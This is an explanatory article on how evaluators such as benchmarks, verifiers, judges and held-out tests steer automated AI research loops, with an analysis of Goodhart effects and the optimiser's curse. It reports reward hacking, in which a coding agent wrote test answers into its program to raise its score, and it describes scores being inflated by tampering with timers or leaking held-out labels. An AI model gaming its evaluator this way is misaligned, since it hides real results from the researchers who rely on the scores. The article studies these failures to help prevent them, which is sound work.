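# Evaluators in automated AI research: how benchmarks, verifiers, learned judges and human scientists decide what counts as progress

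## How an automated research loop works and what the evaluator does in it

An automated research loop is a computer system that improves a piece of work by repeatedly proposing a change, running the changed version, scoring the result, and keeping the change if the score improved. Each new proposal builds on what the system has kept. The work is usually a program, but it can also be a recipe for training an AI model, a mathematical construction, a proof or a research paper. Each version the system tries is called a candidate. The evaluator is whatever gives the candidate its score or verdict, and it can be a test suite, a formula, another AI model or a person.

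Engineers ran loops of this kind well before the current generation of AI. Kahn (2026) recounts in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that researchers at Google, Microsoft and elsewhere have for years searched automatically for better model designs, mostly by random or evolutionary variation, under the name AutoML. Now a large language model can propose the changes. It can read a program and the record of earlier attempts and write a sensible variation, so the search now ranges over arbitrary code. The evaluator now matters more because such a loop may make hundreds of decisions overnight with no person checking one before the next begins.

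### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery, is a convenient example of one full turn of the loop. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), and any Google Cloud customer has been able to run it since July 2026. The user supplies a description of the problem, a seed program that already works, even if badly, and the evaluation code.

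*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains AlphaEvolve's method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The goal is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without forming a triangle or a closed circuit of four lines. The starting program, or seed, might be a few lines of Python that print a mediocre graph. The evaluator runs the program, counts the lines in its graph, and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden triangle or circuit to get the program's score. AlphaEvolve then puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt, along with any advice from the user, and a language model writes a modified program. The evaluator scores the new program in the same way, and high-scoring programs join the pool from which AlphaEvolve selects programs for later prompts.

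The language model changes the graph only by editing the program that draws it. A call to a language model takes far more computation than adding or deleting a line in the graph, but many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so a search among programs can succeed with far fewer attempts. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a good construction instead of building one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

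Evaluators for engineering problems tend to have more parts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for faster code for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator compiles each candidate, encrypts random inputs, runs the computation, decrypts the output and compares it with the right answer. It also rejects any change that would weaken the encryption below a set standard. Only candidates that pass these checks run on a physical chip, and their measured running time is the score. Within 24 hours, the search had cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A human programmer still reviews the winning code before it enters the library.

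With the population of programs taken away, the loop fits in a few lines:

```
best       = starting_code
best_score = evaluate(best)
log        = [(best, best_score)]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(best, log)       # a language model edits the code
    score     = evaluate(candidate)      # run it and measure the result
    add (candidate, score) to log
    if score > best_score:
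        best, best_score = candidate, score    # keep
    # otherwise discard the change and go back to best

return best
```

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a system with almost exactly this design in March 2026. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a coding agent one file to edit, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. Code in a second file, which the agent may not edit, then measures validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the number falls and reverts it otherwise, and it runs about twelve experiments an hour. Kahn reports that in Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

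Autoresearch therefore follows a single chain, in which every candidate descends from the current best. AlphaEvolve keeps many lines of descent and favours some variety in program length and complexity as well as high scores, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one early success. Its predecessor FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in 2023, also evolved a population of programs, but on a smaller scale. According to the comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines against a single metric, needed an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, can evaluate for hours on many machines, can optimise several metrics at once, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

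### Goal, proxy, feedback and selection

People speak loosely of "the score" in such a system, and the word covers several things that can come apart.

The intended goal is what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Karpathy wanted better ways to train language models in general. The proxy score is what the loop measures in place of that goal, in this case the bits per byte of one small model after five minutes of training on one machine. To test whether a better score meant progress toward the goal, Karpathy applied the 20 improvements to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster.

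People are often unclear about their own goals. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, describes experts who spent months discovering the hidden constraints needed to steer the system toward valid solutions. They discovered many of these only after seeing the first results.

The score in the pseudocode above also has two uses. It serves as search feedback when it enters the log, where the language model can read it before making the next proposal, and as the selection score when it determines which candidate survives. The feedback and the selection score can be different. Gorantala and colleagues selected on running time alone but fed back detailed traces showing where the chip had sat idle. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told their agents only whether each new model had beaten the best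 so far, one bit per attempt, while the surrounding software kept the exact scores hidden from them. Across eight machine-learning tasks, the agents did at least as well as they did with full numerical scores. A system can apparently make good proposals from very little feedback, provided that selection is sound.

Separating feedback from selection also allows a held-out test, which uses data or tests that the search never sees to check whether a gain is real. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named Arbor, whose agents may consult a development score as often as they like. However, a candidate replaces the current best only if it also improves on a held-out evaluation. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) is stricter. The researcher scores the held-out data once, after the search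 has ended, and the data are not in the agent's workspace before then, so the test cannot influence the search. By contrast, each time Arbor admits or refuses a candidate, a little information about the held-out data passes into the search, which matters over a long run.

### The scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose a team wants a training run to go faster without hurting the model. That sentence is an intended goal, and there are several reasonable ways to turn it into a rule. One is to reward speed, another is to reward low validation loss after a fixed time, and a third is to trade the two off. The instruction file of an adaptation for Apple computers, also named *autoresearch*, takes the third course. It accepts a loss up to 0.003 worse if training speed rises by more than 25%, and rejects an improvement smaller than 0.005 if speed drops by more than 15%. Here is how the rules would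 treat three changes, with invented figures:

| Change | Validation loss | Training speed | Speed only | Loss only | Apple version's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much narrower model | 0.300 worse | 80% faster | keep | discard | discard |
| Less precise arithmetic | 0.002 worse | 30% faster | keep | discard | keep |
| One extra layer | 0.002 better | 20% slower | discard | keep | discard |

Each rule keeps a different set of changes. Later proposals build on the changes the loop has kept, so the three searches would soon be working on different programs. None of the rules would detect a change that made the model worse at handling a kind of text missing from the validation data.

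The rule also includes the conditions of measurement. In a five-minute run, a small model that gets through more training steps can beat a larger one that would have won given an hour. The agent's instructions in the Apple version give this as the reason a model of depth 4 typically outperforms one of depth 8. Karpathy accepts that the loop therefore finds the best model for one machine and one time budget, and that results from different machines are not comparable.

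The amount of progress a score shows also depends on how much of the work it covers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one heavily used piece of the code behind Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A loop scored on that piece of code would show far more progress from the same change than a loop scored on the whole training run.

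It is also doubtful that the measurement is steady enough to support thresholds as fine as 0.003. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of an Apple port of autoresearch on a Mac mini. Runs of the same recipe that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise the model had a standard deviation of 0.038, more than ten times the threshold. Large effects still stood out, such as the gain from halving the depth setting, which was about nine times the noise. For small effects, the paper cites a separate estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code, that a check using one random seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

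### Kinds of evaluator

The evaluators described so far are pieces of code that return a number. Loops use other evaluators for research outputs that no short program can measure.

| Evaluator | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model or program, run on a fixed set of questions or data | An accuracy, a loss or a rank |
| Compiler and tests | Source code | Error messages, a pass or fail for each test, often a running time |
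| Numerical verifier | A mathematical object, such as a graph | A number for its quality, with penalties for broken conditions |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | A formal statement and a formal proof of it | Accept or reject |
| Reward model (a model trained to predict people's preferences) | A task and a response to it | A predicted rating |
| Language-model judge (a language model prompted to grade) | A piece of work, often with written criteria | A grade, a ranking or comments |
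| Human | A result, paper, program or proof | A verdict or a preference, usually with reasons |

Practical systems chain several of these evaluators together. The encryption project ran a compiler, then tests, then a timer, then a human reviewer. For one problem in finite geometry, Georgiev and colleagues took a construction that had scored well in AlphaEvolve, had a second AI system derive a proof that the construction works in general, and a third translate the proof into Lean. The accepted proof covers every case in the formal statement, not just the cases the evaluator ran to produce the numerical score.

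### Reward hacking, overfitting and honest failure

Most candidate changes fail in obvious ways. Either the program crashes, or the score drops and the loop discards the change. About 680 of Karpathy's 700 experiments produced no improvement. Such failures use computing time but don't mislead anyone. A result is misleading when the score rises without bringing the intended goal any closer.

Ordinary overfitting is the most familiar way this happens. A candidate overfits when it fits the data used for scoring better than fresh data of the same kind. Bertran and colleagues express this as the gap R(h) − R_val(h), where R(h) is the expected error of model h on new data and R_val(h) is its error on the validation data that guided the search. The gap can arise without any trick. Out of many attempts, a few will match chance features of the sample, and the loop keeps them because they score well.

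In one example from Shin's economic forecasts, the agent looked for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area growth. In three independent searches, totalling 661 experiments, it found methods whose errors were 14%, 49% and 19% lower than those of a plain average. On later data, the first two still beat the average, by about 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse. The third method was statistically respectable, and its search score did not distinguish it from the two that lasted.

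Reward hacking, by contrast, means raising the proxy score by exploiting the measurement. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) came across it by accident in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They asked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that recognises which verses of the Quran a person has recited, using error-prone automatic transcripts. Both agents arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex carried on and reached an average error about ten times lower, largely by writing the answers to individual test recordings into the program. It did this in all three of its runs, writing in between 19 and 41 verse numbers each time. The evaluator made this easy because it scored candidates on the same recordings the agent was working with and printed the correct verses whenever a candidate got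 one wrong.

The instructions did not forbid this, as Askarbekuly and colleagues point out, but reward hacking is defined by how the score rose, not by whether the agent meant to cheat. When the team hid the answers, isolated the runs from one another, set aside held-out recordings and told both agents that they had done so, the memorised verses disappeared. Because the team made all four changes at once, the experiment cannot show which of them was responsible. The hacking had also hidden good engineering by Codex, which recognised and split verses more accurately than Claude Code on the held-out recordings.

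The boundary between hacking and overfitting is not sharp. A program full of memorised answers also overfits, since it scores worse on new data, so a large gap on a held-out test is not enough by itself to distinguish a hacked method from an unlucky one, and somebody has to read the code. How much an agent overfits also depends on what it can access and what its instructions say. Bertran and colleagues normally let their agents query the validation data only through a scoring program. In that setup, a fresh agent could largely match the results from a 32-token description of the strategy, which is too short to hold much memorised detail. When they gave the agents the validation data directly and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

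Held-out data protect much less against flaws in the scoring code. A training program that tampered with the timer would look just as fast on held-out data, because the same timer measures both. AlphaEvolve has found similar loopholes in some of its mathematical verifiers.

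## Why selecting on an incomplete score departs from the goal

There are three reasons a score can rise without progress toward the goal. The score may be noisy, so a candidate can win by luck. It may omit something that matters, which a candidate can then sacrifice for a higher score. Or the candidate may be able to affect the measurement, as Codex did when it wrote test answers into its program. These errors need different remedies. For example, a larger test set reduces noise but doesn't correct an omission or prevent tampering.

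Writers usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that go by that name. The basketball examples below come from Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

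| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example | In a research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a lucky error | A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best 6'3" professional | A training recipe wins because of a lucky random seed |
| Extremal | The usual link between score and goal fails at extreme scores | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Code tuned ever harder for speed loses accuracy that nobody measures |
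| Causal | Something raises the score by a route that does not pass through the goal | Someone practises basketball in order to grow taller | A model writes longer answers because good answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different aim exploits the choice of score | Players lie about their height | An agent told to maximise its score memorises the test |

Noise in the score produces the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Omission mostly produces the extremal variant, because an unmeasured quality tends to stay within its normal range among ordinary candidates and to drop sharply only under strong selection. Omission can also produce the causal variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no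 more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation", a form of causal Goodhart, for a candidate's influence over its own measurement. When an agent does this because somebody rewards the score, they call it a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Garrabrant points out that choosing between finished algorithms by their results on test inputs cannot produce the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the choice does not change how any of them performs. A research loop loses that protection when the language model reads the scores and edits the next candidate to raise them.

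### Noise and the optimiser's curse

A candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value, meaning how well it serves the intended goal, and X is the error in the score. Even if the error averages zero for every candidate, the winner's error averages more than zero, because a candidate is more likely to win if its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard normal error (mean zero, standard deviation one). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of it is error.

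The usual case is that candidates do differ in value. Let V and X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Their sum then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. If κ(N) is the expected largest of N standard normal draws, the best of N candidates has an expected score of √2 × κ(N). To find what that candidate is worth, use the standard result for normal variables with mean zero:

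E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Here the two variances are equal, so a candidate is worth half its score on average. For 10 candidates, κ is about 1.54, so the winner scores about 2.18 and is worth about 1.09. For 1,000 candidates, κ is about 3.24, so the winner scores about 4.58 and is worth about 2.29.

The larger search found a better candidate, but that candidate's score was too high by 2.29, compared with 1.09 in the smaller search. Under these assumptions, the curse inflates the reported score without making the choice worse, and Garrabrant advises picking the highest score anyway. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. In this example the adjustment halves every score, so the order stays the same. If some candidates had noisier scores than others, the adjustment would discount those more heavily and could change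 the winner. The problem is also smaller when one option is clearly ahead. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation figures but kept the finding that expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

The curse is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a team trains one recipe 100 times, changing only the random seed, and tests each model on 400 questions. Every model has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard deviation of one measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.29 percentage points, and κ(100) is about 2.51. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 70 + 2.51 × 2.29, or 75.7%. A team that published this score would report a gain of nearly six points, even though changing the seed had not improved the model. An agent that reruns its recipe until it gets a good score inflates its result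 in the same way, on a smaller scale.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. Models trained by the same recipe tend to find the same questions hard, so a test set that happens to contain few hard questions raises all their scores. This shared luck doesn't affect how the seeds rank, and it averages out over many possible test sets. Only luck specific to each seed inflates the winning score. If the errors of any two seeds have correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). If two models with 70% accuracy made independent errors, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of the questions. If they differ on only 10%, ρ is about 0.76 and the best of 100 seeds scores about 72.8%.

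In measurements, too, the formula that assumes independent errors is pessimistic. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines automated model searches and compares the best test score found with the test score of the model that separate validation data would have picked. The difference grew with the search budget and reached 0.27 points at the largest budget, where a common bound for independent errors allows 1.30. Part of the gap between 0.27 and 1.30 arises because the bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while the study compared it with a good one.

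A loop that keeps any change with a better score will also keep some harmful changes, because it tests many of them. A change that makes a program worse by one standard deviation of the noise will still score as an improvement about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard deviations, so the log shows a gain of about half a standard deviation when the program has lost a whole one. In their experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, with four proposals in each round. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would replace.

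In the main study, which Hu and Tang registered in advance, a loop that reused the same 16 questions ended with a score 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any change that scored higher. One possible reason is that when a change is accepted partly by luck, the next candidate has to beat an inflated score, which already makes the loop stricter. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause. For reporting, they recommend scoring the starting and final versions on fresh questions. Doing so with 64 questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

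### When large errors are common

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so a candidate with an extreme score is most likely both good and somewhat lucky. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a candidate with an extreme score is most likely an ordinary one with a very large error.

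Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for errors that are independent of value. They study what happens to the average value of the candidates scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises indefinitely. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average returns to that of the whole population. If the errors have very light tails and value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so higher-scoring candidates there tend to be worse.

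Suppose that values and errors are standard normal, as above, but that one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, also triggers a glitch that adds 10 to its score. This is a crude stand-in for a heavy tail. A search over 10 candidates almost never includes a glitched one, and its winner has an average value of about 1.08. A search over 1,000 candidates includes at least one glitched candidate 63% of the time, and a glitched candidate then nearly always wins. The winner's average value falls to about 0.97, so searching 100 times as many candidates makes the outcome slightly worse.

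Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because the error may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for those with a true value between −1 and 1. The score is unbiased at every true value, but the highest scores come mainly from the noisy middle group, so even very hard selection finds candidates worth no more than 1. They suspect that such dependence explains the over-optimisation seen in experiments with reward models, since the open reward models they sampled seemed to have light tails.

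### How repeated queries wear out a held-out test

When candidates are fixed before anyone scores them, one test set can evaluate a great many of them. With n test items and k candidates, the largest error in any score is of the order of √(log k / n), which hardly grows as k does. This calculation no longer applies in a research loop, because each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. Every score carries a little information about the particular items in the test set, and that information can shape the next candidate.

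Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how scores can leak information about hidden labels by attacking the kind of public leaderboard run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits lists of random guesses at hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps every list that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Most of the kept lists match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.3%, while the majority vote would score about 57%. Both would have an accuracy of 50% on new data. In general, with k submissions and n hidden labels, the false gain grows as √(k/n), which is far faster as k increases than when the candidates are fixed in advance.

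The Ladder mechanism limits the leak by revealing less about each submission's score. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the best so far by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than the margin.

This helps because the record can improve only a limited number of times. If errors run from 0 to 1 and each improvement must exceed 0.01, there can be no more than about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive. The number of different histories a participant could see is then small enough for the argument about fixed candidates to cover every submission that could arise in any of them. Blum and Hardt prove that, however the participant chooses submissions, the published record differs from the true score of the best submission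 so far by at most the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), with high probability. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only about a quarter. No mechanism can reduce the worst-case error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even for submissions fixed in advance.

The Ladder gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far. It also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A team of agents that each queried a separate Ladder and then pooled their results would presumably also increase the number of test items needed.

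Constants matter in a real run, and Bertran and colleagues work them out for their one-bit feedback, a stricter version of the Ladder. They allow 50 queries and at most seven improvements, with 5,000 validation examples. About 14 million possible histories end in a seventh improvement. With 95% confidence, the first model's measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh record-holder's is within 4.7.

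Ordinary use of a test set often does much less damage than the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that public scores differed from scores on the reserved data by no more than chance would explain, even though Kaggle had published plain scores. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder's rule themselves. An agent that studies its score after every small edit does not follow that rule.

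### What the score leaves out

Unlimited test data would eliminate all the errors above, but not the error from leaving part of the goal out of the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this omission without noise. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.

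In a simple example with two attributes, a team has 100 hours of computing to divide between making a model accurate on a benchmark and making it robust to unusual inputs. Each attribute has diminishing returns, with a value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, and the model's true value is the sum of the two. The evaluator measures only accuracy.

| Hours on accuracy | Hours on robustness | Proxy score | True value |
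|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 11.98 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At first the proxy score and the true value rise together, so a team that checked only the early results would conclude that the benchmark was a good guide. After the halfway point, true value falls with every gain in the score, and it ends lower than it was at the start of the search.

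Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this score, true value rises, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two of the four attributes they score.

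Their theorem proves that, for any level of true value, however low, pushing the proxy score to its limit will leave true value at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, the damage stops at 10 because robustness cannot go below zero. The theorem assumes that true value and the proxy score both rise continuously with every attribute they include, that resources are limited, and that the optimiser pushes the proxy score all the way to its limit. It also assumes, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the contributions of the attributes simply add up, this last condition holds if returns diminish towards zero and costs do not.

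The assumption most open to question is that the optimiser fully maximises the score. A real loop stops when its budget runs out, and it may start from code so inefficient that it can improve both speed and accuracy for a long time before it has to trade one for the other. The theorem does not establish how soon that trade-off begins.

### Why a perfectly safe proxy is so rare

One might hope to find an incomplete score that never leads a search astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the hope precise. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy is unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ in the set under consideration for which

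J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving to a policy with a higher proxy score may leave the true reward unchanged but must never reduce it. This definition of hacking covers more than exploiting the measurement, since a score that merely leaves something out can also fail this condition.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. If one set of clean rooms scores higher than another on that proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

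Suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 1 to the owner but has a proxy score of 0. Another cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. It is worth 0.1 to the owner, but its proxy score is also 0.1, so the proxy ranks it higher. With random policies, the robot can therefore raise its score by gaining a tiny amount of what the score includes, even if it loses a large amount of what the score omits.

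Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help.

For a finite list of policies, such as a few thousand fixed programs scored in a loop, an unhackable and still informative proxy always exists. But checking that a given score qualifies would require knowing the true ranking of those programs, which would make the score unnecessary.

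The definition is also demanding because a single reversed pair is enough to fail it, even if no search would ever visit that pair. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a milder test in *Correlated Proxies*. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some baseline policy, they count optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy is worse than that baseline. If the baseline is the division of 10 and 90 hours in the table, a search that stops at 80 hours on accuracy passes and one that continues to 95 fails.

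### When a candidate can affect its own measurement

Manheim and Garrabrant's example of metric manipulation is a teacher who alters the grades. The grades rise without any change in learning, and the altered grades no longer give any information about it. A program in a research loop can similarly raise its score without doing the task better if it runs alongside its scoring code and has access to the timer or the expected answers.

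Like the glitch in the earlier calculation, such an error can be far larger than any real improvement. It is also likely to spread. The glitch struck one candidate in 1,000 at random, but once a candidate in a loop has a trick that raises its score, its descendants inherit it, and candidates without it can no longer compete.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect deliberate manipulation in their experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret from the agents it judges, but doubts this would work against an agent much more intelligent than its judges.

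### When optimising an imperfect score still helps

If noise is the only problem, selecting on the score helps as long as large errors are rare and independent of the candidate's quality. The loop can then search as hard as its budget allows, provided that someone measures the final gain on fresh data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, which might be true in a field where a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

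The score must also remain reliable for the candidates the search reaches. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, since a relation checked on typical candidates may fail on extreme ones. New data on typical candidates will not reveal the failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model is accurate on the available data and its users split their sample properly. The choice that looks best under the model lies where data are scarce, and none of its predicted benefit is real. In such cases, Garrabrant advises choosing a candidate with a high score but not the very highest, or penalising candidates that differ greatly from familiar ones.

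Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for omissions. One is to hold the unmeasured attributes fixed, as the encryption project's security standard does, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This remedy works only for attributes that somebody has thought to protect.

The other way is to score the attributes that currently matter most and revise the score as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small step guided by such a score increases the true value, if the optimiser reduces unmeasured attributes only where doing so increases the measured ones. In the example with 100 hours, an extra hour of accuracy is at first worth three times as much as an hour of robustness, so a score based on accuracy alone is a sound guide. At 50 hours the two are worth the same, and the team has to stop or change the score. The proxy score keeps rising steadily past this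 point, so the team can identify the point only by measuring robustness as well.

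## Benchmarks and held-out test sets as evaluators

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its builder chooses the tasks, defines success on each, picks a baseline, and decides how to combine the results into one score. A research loop can then use that score to compare ways of training a model for days without consulting anyone. Which way scores better depends on all of the builder's choices, including some that look like minor details.

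### From a research question to a number

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, since an accuracy of 74% may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Benchmarks for research agents therefore usually place each result between two reference points:

normalised score = (result − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is a score of this kind for experiments in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The lower reference is the weak model's accuracy, and the upper reference is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose these are 60% and 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% after training only on the weak model's labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0.97 would mean an accuracy of 79.4%. Measurement error affects the PGR more when the gap between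 the references is small. An error of one point in the strong model's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points and by 0.2 if it is 5 points.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, apply the formula to a much wider range of research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could improve the process that builds them. The benchmark, which the data company Scale AI released on December 2, has 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing model architectures and building evaluators. Each task starts from working code, whose score is the lower reference. The upper reference is the best score that is possible in theory, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss. On one task the starting code solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed

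(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 63 / 89 ≈ 0.71

or 71% of the gap.

An agent gets up to 12 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, and may run a validation script as often as it likes. The graders then copy its submission into a clean environment and score it on a hidden test. Yi and Gosai tested 13 models, with three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 25 to 26%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

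These percentages are hard to judge because Yi and Gosai say that the theoretical best is not always achievable, and they give no score for human researchers. Suppose a pre-training task uses loss on ordinary text, with zero as the ideal. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get close to zero. Cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would be a substantial improvement, yet it would close less than 7% of the gap. The poor results on pre-training may partly reflect such a scale. The rules also give an invalid submission a score of 0 and a valid one that falls below the baseline a negative score, so an agent that had made things worse would score higher by submitting something invalid.

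The lower reference point matters just as much. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, meaning a language model that has only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one H100 to raise its score on a chosen test. It averages the results over four base models and seven tests, giving more weight to the tests on which ordinary instruction training helps least. The base models average 7.5%, and their developers' instruction-tuned versions average 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, which closes 36% of the gap between those two averages.

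Base models do badly on such tests partly because they answer in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they average 18.1%. Measured from that baseline, the same agent closed only 15% of the gap.

### What an average hides

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times on each of 36 research tasks and scored the results from 0 to 1 relative to a poor starting solution and an expert's solution. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 on the average of the three runs, but by 0.122 on the best of the three. The weaker models could often reach a competitive solution but did so less reliably. A team that can run a model three times, and has fresh data to choose between the results, gets something close to the best run, while a team that runs it once should expect the average.

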